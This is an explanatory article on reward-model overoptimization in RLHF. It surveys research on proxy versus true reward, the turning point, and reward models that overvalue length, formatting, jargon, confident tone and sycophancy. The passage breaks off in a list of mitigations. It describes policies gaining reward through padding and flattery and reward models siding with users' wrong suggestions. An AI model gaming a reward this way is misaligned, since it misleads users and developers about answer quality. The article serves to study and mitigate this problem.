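# Response length and other overvalued features as the cause of falling true reward in RLHF

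## Proxy reward, true reward and the turning point

To train a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect pairs of answers, ask people to choose the better one in each pair, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. This score, the proxy reward, stands in for the true reward, the actual quality of the answer, which nobody can compute directly.

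At first, optimizing against the proxy reward raises the true reward too. In many experiments, true reward then levels off and begins to fall while proxy reward keeps rising. The amount of optimization at which true reward peaks is called the turning point, and optimization past it is called overoptimization. This pattern is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

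A common explanation for the fall in true reward is that reward models overvalue a few surface features of answers, above all length. Reward models tend to score longer answers higher than their quality warrants (length bias), and on this explanation they do much the same for headings, bullet points and a confident tone. A feature is overvalued when it raises the reward model's score by more than it raises true reward, and spurious when it adds nothing to true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general claim that strong optimization pushes a model toward kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score. If this is right, anyone training a model could tell where true reward peaks by watching its answers grow longer and more heavily formatted.

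Overvalued features may account for both the gain in proxy reward and the later fall in true reward. They may also predict the turning point, so that someone who monitors them knows when to stop. None of these three claims follows from the others, so each needs its own evidence. If a model's whole gain in proxy reward comes from longer answers, but the extra length is harmless padding, true reward stays flat. Length could also cause the fall while answers lengthen at the same rate before and after the peak in true reward, in which case a plot of length would show nothing unusual at the peak.

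### From preference pairs to a trained policy

The standard reward model, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, is a language model with one extra layer, which turns the model's internal state at the last token of an answer into a single number. Write R(x, y) for the number it gives to answer y on prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, converts two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

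P(y₀ preferred to y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training raises the probability that the formula assigns to the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and a score means nothing by itself. It also doesn't include the reasons for a choice, so the model can lower its training loss by using any property of the text that helps separate preferred answers from rejected ones, whether or not people preferred them for that property.

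*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) lists PPO and DPO among the widely used algorithms for training on preferences. Best-of-n is the simplest alternative. All these methods change the policy, which is the language model treated as a probability distribution over answers, so researchers need to measure how far the policy has moved. They usually use KL distance. For each answer the new policy produces, they take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting one. The KL distance is the average of these logarithms. It is measured in nats and is zero if the policy hasn't changed.

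Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm. It samples answers from the policy, scores them, and shifts probability toward the high scorers in many small steps. Developers usually add a penalty for distance. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the quantity that PPO then maximizes as

R(x, y) − λ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

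where π is the current policy, π₀ the starting policy, and λ the strength of the penalty (they write β for it, a letter needed for something else below). The penalty is there because the reward model learned from answers that π₀ produced. As π drifts away, the reward model has to score answers unlike any in its training data.

Best-of-n draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the policy's weights. This still counts as optimization, because the kept answers follow a different distribution from the drawn answers. The KL distance between the two distributions is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

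Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. The policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/λ). *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also uses this result and credits it to the DPO paper. Solving for R gives λ log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula is applied to two answers to the same prompt, which leaves a loss on the policy itself. The proxy reward is still present implicitly, and true reward still rises and then falls. As Aouad and colleagues note, Rafailov and colleagues found this pattern in 2024 for methods of this kind.

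### A gold reward in place of people

Plotting the curve of true reward would require asking people to judge fresh answers at every stage of a long run, in numbers large enough to detect small differences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a reward model in place of people. The model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They treated its score as the true reward in their experiment. A measured stand-in for true reward like this is called a gold reward.

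The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, separately with best-of-n and PPO, and recorded the gold score as the policy changed. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled gold scores to unit variance. They used no KL penalty in the PPO runs except in the experiment that tested one.

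Gold reward rose and then fell, under both methods. The researchers plotted it against d, the square root of KL distance, and found that two short formulas fit the curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α is roughly the return on moving away from the starting policy, and β sets how fast that return decays. The researchers found both forms by trying out candidates, not by deriving them from theory. The reinforcement learning form has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they say it probably fails near the start. The best-of-n form has passed a harder test. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the curve when they extended n to 60,000, about 10 nats. They found no satisfactory fit for the proxy scores.

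### Where the curves turn

The turning point is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so

d* = α / (2β)

and the gold reward at that distance is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score. It is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which vanishes when log d = α/β − 1, so

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

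with a peak height of β times d*. The gold reward is back to zero at twice the turning distance under best-of-n, and at e ≈ 2.72 times the turning distance under reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues published their coefficients only as plots, so the values of α and β here are invented. With α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. This turning point is at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples to reach.

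| Samples n | KL distance (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Under best-of-n sampling, gold reward declines slowly because each further nat of KL divergence requires nearly three times as many samples. Bringing it back to zero would take about 200 billion samples. Reinforcement learning does not have this constraint. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, its gold reward peaks at d = 4.48, or about 20 nats, and reaches zero at about 148 nats.

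The location of the peak is very sensitive to β, so calculating it in advance requires knowing β fairly precisely. Raising β from 0.2 to 0.25 in the best-of-n example moves the turning point from about 1,400 samples to about 150. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 in the reinforcement learning example moves the turning point from 20 nats to 7.4. But the curve is flat near its peak. Under best-of-n, missing d* by 20% in either direction loses only 4% of the peak gold reward, and under reinforcement learning, overshooting by 20% loses about 2%. For larger errors, overshooting is worse than stopping early. A reinforcement learning run that stops at half the right distance loses 15% of the peak, while one that continues to twice the distance loses 39%. A warning signal can therefore be useful without being precise, provided it comes early.

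All of this assumes that true reward has a single peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which expected true reward under best-of-n has at most one stationary point, whether plotted against n or KL distance. Under those conditions, the stationary point can also be a minimum, with true reward falling first and rising later.

### What moves the turning point

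Performance improved smoothly with proxy size in the 2022 experiment. Both best-of-n coefficients varied approximately logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every size, while β shrank as proxies grew. With α fixed, a smaller β moves the turning point, exp(α/β − 1), outward, so a larger reward model allows more optimization before true reward declines. These regular trends let Gao and colleagues predict peak scores across proxy sizes.

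Policy size had little effect on where the gold score peaked. The 6-billion-parameter policy started higher and gained less than the 1.2-billion one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance. The KL penalty made the run settle at a shorter distance, much like early stopping, but did not change the gold reward available at any given distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. PPO needed a far larger KL distance than best-of-n to get the same improvement, so a turning point measured in nats for one method can't be applied directly to the other.

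More training data raised gold scores and softened the decline, but the coefficients showed no clear trend with the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues studied this relationship using a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most a constant times √min(K, log M), where K is the KL distance and M the number of comparisons (leaving aside a factor for how many answers are relevant to a given prompt). Once K exceeds log M, further optimization no longer raises this limit. In the experiments, peak gold reward under best-of-n grew roughly in proportion to √log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M fit the results very well (R² of 0.992), but log M fit almost as well (0.990), so it is clearer that the growth is slow than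 exactly what form it takes. Five hundred times more data raises √log M by only about 40%.

They advise letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. This rule for where to stop doesn't depend on any property of the answers, so it is an alternative to watching their length. However, the experiments tested the height of the peak, while the advice about its location rests on the theory.

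### The same curve with newer models, and what β leaves out

Later experiments have found the same rise and fall in true reward that Gao found in models of the GPT-3 generation. Wolf and colleagues used PPO to train a 410-million-parameter policy against proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters, with labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round of training, gold reward collapsed beyond a KL distance of about 200 nats and fell below zero. Repeating the cycle with fresh comparisons of the new policy's answers prevented the collapse, although some overoptimization remained after four rounds. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when a language model graded answers against a written checklist.

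The turning point is real and, within one experimental setting, fairly regular. But the curves only relate a score to a distance and contain no information about the answers. The plot would look the same whether length bias produced all of β or many small, unrelated faults did. Gao and colleagues expect β to come mostly from answers that fall outside the reward model's training data, and they use answer length as an illustration. Their fits cannot be used to test this view, because α and β summarize whatever the policy changed as it moved away from its starting point.

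The gold reward was itself a model's score. The paper's appendix includes a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 returned the correct answer, "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado, which scored far higher on the proxy and far lower on the gold model, at −0.34, as overoptimization predicts. Best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about a pothole as a structural vulnerability, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer.

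The difficulty is serious for a question about length, although a single riddle proves little about averages. The gold model learned from human comparisons and may have a length bias of its own. If it does, its labels pass the bias on to every proxy, longer answers raise both scores, and padding counts as improvement in the experiment. The β in these fits can reflect only how much more a proxy rewards length than the gold model does. Length could therefore do more harm to true reward than a gold curve shows.

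## How reward models come to overvalue length and style

The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't mention length. If a reward model scores long answers too highly, the cause must lie in the comparisons it learned from, or in which patterns a network picks up from them most easily. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined both. They trained reward models based on Llama-7B, a language model from early 2023, on three datasets whose preferences come from different places:

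- WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons in which people chose between long answers to general questions.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from technical StackExchange forums, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs and no human judges. A language model writes both answers, and its instructions decide which one counts as preferred. The prompt for the worse answer may, for instance, ask for unhelpful output.

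### A small imbalance and a strong correlation

Always picking the longer answer would match the WebGPT labels 55.7% of the time, the Stack labels 59.6% and the RLCD labels 63.1%. These imbalances are modest, but the trained reward models depended on length far more than they suggest. Singhal and colleagues measured this by drawing eight answers to each prompt, computing the correlation between length and reward among the eight, and averaging over prompts. Comparing answers to the same prompt is the relevant test because best-of-n also chooses among answers to one prompt.

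| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Reward model accuracy | Length correlation | Accuracy, balanced data | Length correlation, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

The labels can favor the longer answer only 56% of the time even though the reward model's scores have a 0.72 correlation with length. Suppose a reward model learned nothing from WebGPT except which answer is longer. To match the labels, it would score the longer answer only about 0.23 points higher, which is log(0.557/0.443). But nothing else would affect its scores, so they would follow length almost perfectly. A correlation of 0.72 means that length accounts for about half of the variation in scores, since 0.72² is 0.52. A weak preference for length can account for that much if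 the model has learned little else. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so a small lead for the longer answer affects its choice as much as a large one.

WebGPT fits this account well. It has the smallest imbalance of the three datasets and the highest correlation, and its reward model is only six points more accurate than always picking the longer answer. RLCD fits less well. Its reward model beats that rule by 17 points, so it has clearly learned more than length, but its correlation is still 0.67. Moving to a 13-billion-parameter model raised accuracy only slightly, so small model size doesn't seem to be the main problem on these datasets.

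The direction of the bias also depends on the data. When the researchers trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3. A short refusal is usually harmless, so these judgments favour shorter responses.

### Confident predictions follow length

To see where the bias arises, Singhal and colleagues tracked individual training pairs over five passes through the data. They defined the reward model's confidence on a pair as the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, averaged over the last four passes. The value is positive when the model favors the preferred answer and negative when it favors the rejected one, and a larger magnitude means greater confidence.

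Confidence stayed near zero for most pairs, which means the model never learned to tell their two answers apart. The researchers grouped the pairs by confidence and checked how often the preferred answer in each group was the longer one. This share rose steadily with confidence, from a minority of pairs where the model was confidently wrong to a majority where it was confidently right. When the model scored two answers very differently, it therefore mostly favoured the longer one, whichever answer was labelled as preferred.

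Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small set of easy, length-biased examples disproportionately affects training because the model can't learn clear features from the rest. This is plausible, since length works the same way on every prompt, while the qualities that make a good answer about magnets are little help in judging one about Korean grammar. But the plot alone doesn't establish it, because any model that relies on length will be most confident where the lengths differ, whatever caused the reliance. The researchers also retrained on about half of each dataset, selected by confidence. The correlation with length fell to 0.31 on Stack but only to 0.67 on WebGPT and 0.57 on RLCD, and accuracy dropped on all three. So if a small set of examples is responsible, this selection didn't isolate it.

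Balancing the data by length is a more direct test. The researchers grouped pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, in steps of 10 tokens. They then discarded pairs until the preferred answer was, for example, 20 tokens longer exactly as often as it was 20 tokens shorter. The correlation with length vanished on both Stack and WebGPT. On Stack, the model still reached 61.9% accuracy, so it had learned something other than length. On WebGPT, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above guessing. Some of the loss may come from training on fewer pairs.

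On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and Singhal and colleagues conclude that the bias there is harder to eliminate. This may be because balancing equalizes only length. If the preferred answers engage with the request and give details, while the rejected ones are evasive at the same length, the model can learn to reward detail. When it scores new answers to a prompt, the more detailed ones will tend to be longer, so reward will again correlate with length. Part of the remaining correlation would then reflect a preference for detail, which people do want, but the experiment can't show how large that part is.

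The researchers had better results with a method that doesn't target length. They added 25% more pairs, in which an answer to the prompt was labeled better than an answer written for a different prompt. The correlation between length and score dropped to between 0.35 and 0.43 on the three datasets, with no loss of accuracy. This supports the idea that reward models rely on length when they lack other features that are easy to learn. Once the model could also learn whether an answer addresses the question, length accounted for less of the score.

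### Lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

Natural answers differ in many ways at once, so a correlation can't show which property raised the score. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore rewrote answers to change one property at a time. They studied length, structure (lists in place of prose), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many general claims in place of a few specific ones).

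For each property, the researchers took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each one to exaggerate that property. They then had the model rewrite the exaggerated answer to produce a new plain version. Because both answers in each pair were rewrites, any quirks of the rewriting model were likely to appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers compared these judgments with those of four reward models trained on Skywork, a widely used preference dataset, and of three general language models used as judges.

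They report that, overall, the models preferred the exaggerated answer in more than 60% of pairs (skew) and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% (miscalibration). A coin toss would disagree in 50%, so the models were not much better than chance at predicting what people would choose on these pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

Both rates are needed because a reward model can strongly prefer a feature without overvaluing it. The models preferred the list in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose lists about as often, and the models disagreed with them in only 12.6% of cases. By this measure, reward models do not overvalue lists. They preferred flattering answers slightly less often than people did, yet disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs, so they often chose flattery where people did not, and the reverse. The language models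 acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, against about 50% for people, so if such a judge supplied the gold reward, flattery would count as improvement.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the origin of these preferences in 2,500 training pairs from Skywork. When only one answer in a pair had a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The corresponding figure for jargon was 54.4%. As in WebGPT, this slight preference in the labels accompanies a much stronger one in the trained model.

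The correlations on the rewritten pairs are the clearest sign of overvaluation. Averaged over the five properties, having more of a property correlated at −0.12 with being chosen by people and +0.36 with being chosen by the reward model. The paper describes the properties as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences than of people's. The difference in sign matters more than this ratio, because it means exaggerating a property made people slightly less likely to choose a response but raised its reward model score. The average hides differences between the properties, as the result for lists shows.

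These numbers are rough because, with 100 pairs, a rate near 40% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The rewrites are also deliberately excessive. One turns a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". A reward model that scores such a sentence too highly might still accurately score ordinary answers, which differ only modestly in jargon. But a policy under strong optimization may also produce excessive answers, and the exaggerated pairs are a more informative test for that case.

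### Length bias in newer reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and many now select their training data to avoid it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how well this has worked, using five reward models. Four were near the top of RewardBench 2, a standard leaderboard, and the fifth was a 2023 model based on DeBERTa, an older and smaller kind of network.

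They used school maths problems, where a solution can be made longer while its answer stays correct. For each problem they collected a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length (171 and 184 words on average) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). They checked how often each reward model scored each correct version above the incorrect solution. A model without length bias would do this equally often for both versions. In a separate test, they sampled 64 answers to each of 512 general instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark and measured the correlation between length and reward for each instruction.

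| Reward model | Correct solution beats incorrect | Padded correct solution beats incorrect | Length correlation within a prompt, general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.168 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.088 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.065 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.134 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.061 |

The DeBERTa model shows the classic bias toward long answers. It does no better than chance when the correct and incorrect solutions are equally long, but it prefers the correct one 84% of the time when that one is padded. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Padding the correct solution makes them more likely to prefer the wrong one, by 25 percentage points for the AllenAI model. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because the developers curated the training data to remove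 the preference for long answers. They infer this without having trained the same model with and without the curation.

On general instructions, the correlations for all five models are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023. The answers and prompts differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but reward models evidently no longer always have a strong preference for longer answers to the same prompt. For the three Skywork models, the effect of length even changes direction: they score longer answers slightly higher on general instructions, but padding reduces their accuracy on maths.

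The measured correlation between length and reward also depends on whether answers to different prompts are pooled. When Fein and colleagues pooled answers to all prompts in RewardBench 2, the four newer models had length correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, much higher than the within-prompt values for general instructions. If some prompts call for long answers and also tend to receive high scores, the pooled correlation rises even if length doesn't affect scores within any one prompt. An audit that reports only the pooled correlation can therefore greatly overstate how much a policy would gain from writing longer answers.

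Other biases have persisted. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the five models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, so reward models still favor a confident tone. Fein and colleagues also tested for sycophancy by adding a user's wrong suggestion to questions that a reward model had answered correctly without it. The models then switched to the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

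They also describe two biases that they consider new for reward models. The first is that when a question lists several possible answers, the score of the correct one depends on its place in the list. The DeBERTa model favoured the last option, and the newer models tended to favour the first.

The second is a preference for the style of particular language models. The researchers calculated how probable each of 4,800 answers was under a given language model compared with the median of nine others. An answer that is unusually probable under one model reads like that model's writing. They then correlated this relative probability with the reward. The average strength of the correlation was only about 0.1, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text that resembled the output of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Someone who monitors only length and formatting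 would miss this preference.

Fein and colleagues sort these biases into simple and complex ones according to whether a simple repair works. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the answer as a long vector of numbers, h. The researchers averaged this vector over padded answers and over concise ones, and took the difference as a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from each answer's vector,

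h′ = h − (p · h) p,

and computed the score from h′. If the bias shrinks and accuracy survives, the bias counts as simple. Length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of options passed this test, though the repair for order worked only partly. Sycophancy didn't. On maths questions, removing the direction for agreement made the AllenAI model give in to wrong suggestions more often (89% of cases, up from 76%). It also made the model accept correct suggestions far less often on questions it had got wrong by itself (28%, down from 96%). Agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong apparently look much alike inside the model.

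The evidence that model style is a complex bias is weaker. In a second test, the researchers trained a simple classifier to detect each bias from the vectors, removed the direction it used, and then trained another. For style, the second classifier did little better than chance on four of the five models, as it did for most of the simple biases. The researchers present the division between simple and complex biases as a practical one, based on which repairs work.

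### When readers want the longer answer

People may also be right to value length. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose a method for removing length bias, but acknowledge in their limitations section that human preference may depend on length. People often rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief and vague one, and some prompts ask for a long answer. A reward model whose scores had no correlation with length would then fail to match human preferences.

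*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo et al., 2025) argues that the right weight for length depends on the question. In its example, a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old calls for a longer answer than a question about what makes garlic spicy. The paper divides WebGPT into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" pairs and shows that a reward model trained on balanced data gets 44% of the sensitive pairs wrong, compared with 19% for a standard model. However, a pair counts as length-sensitive simply because annotators chose the longer answer, so any model that relies less on length will lose accuracy on such pairs. The result therefore can't show that the annotators wanted length for its own sake.

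Their better evidence comes from forum posts about academia, cooking, baking and law. The correlation between human ratings and answer length differed by topic, as expected if the value of length depends on the question. The practical benefit of modeling this difference is less certain. A reward model that learned a separate weight for length on each prompt was one percentage point more accurate than the standard model on WebGPT, but the standard model was slightly ahead when the researchers built both on Llama-3-8B or Vicuna-13B.

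Zhao and colleagues found that their standard reward model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, agreed with people on 81% of pairs when the preferred answer was longer and on only 57% when it was shorter. This gap is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because a perfectly rational judge would show one too. The longer answer wins 58% of the time in their test data, so a judge who can't decide from the content should lean toward the longer one.

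A short calculation gives the size of the gap to expect. Suppose the judge has evidence about content that would be right 70% of the time by itself, that this evidence is normally distributed, and that it is unrelated to length. The judge combines it with the 58% odds in the best possible way. Write Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, d for the strength of the evidence (Φ(d/2) = 0.70, so d ≈ 1.05) and b for the log-odds that the longer answer wins (log(0.58/0.42) ≈ 0.32). Then

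accuracy when the longer answer wins = Φ(d/2 + b/d) ≈ 80%

accuracy when the shorter answer wins = Φ(d/2 − b/d) ≈ 59%

These figures nearly match the Qwen model's. The model that Zhao and colleagues based on Gemma2-9B had a wider gap, 81% against 48%, but a judge whose other evidence was right only 65% of the time would come close, at 79% and 49%. The assumptions are crude, and agreement on two numbers doesn't prove that the reward models weigh length correctly. But it does show that a gap of this kind isn't evidence of overvaluation, because a reward model with such a gap may be using length exactly as much as the labels justify.

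A feature can predict readers' preferences well and still be overvalued once a policy is optimized against the reward model. In the comparisons, longer answers win slightly more often partly because some of them contain more of what the reader wanted. If a policy adds words without adding any of that content, a reward model that uses length as a sign of content will still give a higher score. A reward model therefore overvalues length if, when an answer to a given prompt gets longer without conveying more, the score rises by more than readers value the extra words. The rewritten pairs and the padded maths solutions come close to testing this. Label imbalances, correlations and gaps in accuracy don't, because content varies along with length in all of them.

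Overvaluation in this sense varies within a single reward model. In the Skywork models it differs between maths and general instructions, and what readers want differs between topics. It also varies with response length. Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve to their reward model's scores and found that reward climbed steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in places declined slightly. A policy that starts with very short answers can therefore gain much more reward by lengthening them than one that already writes several paragraphs.

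Whether a reward model overvalues length also depends on how true reward is defined. Zhao and colleagues say that human raters favour longer answers disproportionately. A reward model that copies this tendency is accurate if true reward means whatever raters choose. But if true reward means how correct or useful an answer is, the raters overvalue length too, and a reward model could match their choices on every pair and still have a length bias.

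## How much of the reward gain comes from length

A policy can easily raise its score by writing longer answers if the reward model overvalues length, but it might still get most of its reward in other ways. Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gain came from length on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. For each dataset, they started with a publicly available fine-tuned version of Llama-7B and trained it with PPO against that dataset's reward model. They compared its answers to 500 held-out prompts before and after training. Proxy reward rose on all three datasets, and the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

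### Comparing answers of similar length

The researchers sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and calculated the change in average reward from before training to after it in each bucket. They averaged these changes, weighting each bucket by the number of answers it held before and after training combined. The result is the non-length reward gain. Dividing it by the total rise in average reward gives the share of the gain that remains when answers of similar length are compared.

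An invented example with two buckets and 100 answers from each policy shows how this works:

| | Short answers | Long answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80, scoring 0 | 20, scoring 1 | 0.20 |
| After training | 20, scoring 0.1 | 80, scoring 1.1 | 0.90 |

The average reward rises by 0.70, but it rises by only 0.10 among short answers and by the same amount among long ones. The gain not due to length is therefore 0.10, or 14% of the total. The other 0.60 comes from the policy writing 60 more long answers and 60 fewer short ones.

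The two parts always add up to the total if every bucket holds answers from both policies. Write p and q for a bucket's share of the answers before and after training, and r and s for its average reward before and after. Then

total gain = Σ ½(p + q)(s − r) + Σ (q − p) · ½(r + s)

The first sum is the non-length gain and the second is the gain from moving between buckets.

| Dataset | Total gain | Non-length gain | Non-length share | Non-length share, high KL penalty |
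|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% | 19.1% |

Under standard PPO, the shift to longer answers accounts for 98% of the reward gain on WebGPT, 73% on RLCD and 47% on Stack. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the share is lower on Stack because its starting answers were already close to the maximum length of 256 tokens, which left the policy little room to lengthen them, and because technical questions may depend more on other features.

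The last column addresses a weakness in the method. On WebGPT and Stack, the answers from before and after training barely overlap in length. A length bucket with answers from only one policy has no before-and-after difference, so the standard WebGPT result rests on the few answers in buckets with answers from both. The researchers therefore repeated the training with the KL penalty λ raised from 0.04 to 0.12, which kept the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens. The non-length share of the gain rose to 15.1%, mainly because the total gain shrank to 0.20. The non-length gain was 0.03, about the same as before.

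These percentages are rough, because average rewards in another of the paper's tables imply different total gains: 0.70, 0.69 and 1.10 under standard PPO, and 0.39 for WebGPT under the high penalty. Still, these differences are too small to explain the contrast between WebGPT and Stack.

The decomposition also credits length with the effects of features that correlate with it. Suppose the starting policy's long answers score well because they include examples, and training teaches the policy to include examples every time. Its answers then move into the longer buckets, where the starting policy's answers already had examples and scored just as well. The non-length gain is zero, even though the policy has learned to do something readers want.

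*Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model trained with rewards that a program can verify, describes longer output as the main resource behind the model's improvement. Reward rose with the logarithm of average output length between 1,500 and 8,000 tokens. A decomposition by length could attribute much of that improvement to length, even though the reward came from verified results.

Non-length gain can also overstate real improvement. If the policy learns to flatter users without writing more, the extra reward counts as non-length gain. The 53% on Stack may therefore include both real improvement and reward from other overvalued features.

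### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues also ran PPO with the reward model removed. In its place they put a formula that depends only on the number of tokens in the answer:

R*(y) = 1 − | length(y)/L − 1 |

The target length L is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. On WebGPT, a 100-token answer gets a reward of 0.64, a 156-token answer gets the maximum of 1, and a 200-token answer gets 0.72, so writing past the target lowers the policy's reward.

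The researchers used AlpacaFarm as the gold reward. In AlpacaFarm, 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models of the time choose between two answers. The table gives each policy's win rate against the starting policy and the average length of its answers in tokens. For the last row, the researchers did no training and kept the longest of eight answers drawn from the starting policy.

| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
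|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only PPO | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only PPO, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the trained reward models. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about four points, which is too large to tell which did better. The win rates also don't show that the two policies write equally good answers, because the policies were each compared with the starting policy and not with each other.

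Length-only PPO must have changed something besides length, because picking the longest of eight answers (last row) did little or nothing to raise the win rate with the simulated annotators. On RLCD, the longest answer was twice as long as the average starting answer but won only 52% of the time. On WebGPT, it had 41 extra tokens and won 48%, while length-only PPO won 56% with just 18 extra tokens.

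Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty is responsible. Repetitive or broken text would be improbable under the starting policy and so would incur a large penalty. The policy therefore has to reach the target length with text the starting policy might plausibly have written, which may push it toward fuller description. The results on WebGPT and RLCD fit this explanation, since answers there grew longer and won less often when the penalty was removed. On Stack, all four methods produced answers of nearly the same length and won at nearly the same rate, so the results there don't help test the idea.

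Staying close to the starting policy can't be the whole explanation, though. Keeping the longest of eight answers moves the distribution by only about 1.2 nats, according to the best-of-n formula, and it still did worse. This may be because the longest of eight random answers is often one that rambled, whereas training can change how the policy approaches every prompt. PPO may also make a policy's output less random, which could improve the answers whatever the reward. A run with random rewards would help separate these possibilities.

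The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than its headline result suggests, namely that on these datasets a trained reward model added little that the annotators could detect beyond what a target length and a KL penalty achieved together. This doesn't show that the improvement was padding.

### Making longer answers harder to write

If length carries most of the gain, obstructing it should slow the rise in reward. Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO:

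- Reward scaling subtracts a running average from each reward and divides by a running standard deviation.
- The length penalty replaces R with R + (1 − length/N)σ, where N is roughly the starting policy's average length and σ is the running standard deviation of the reward. An answer of length 2N loses one standard deviation.
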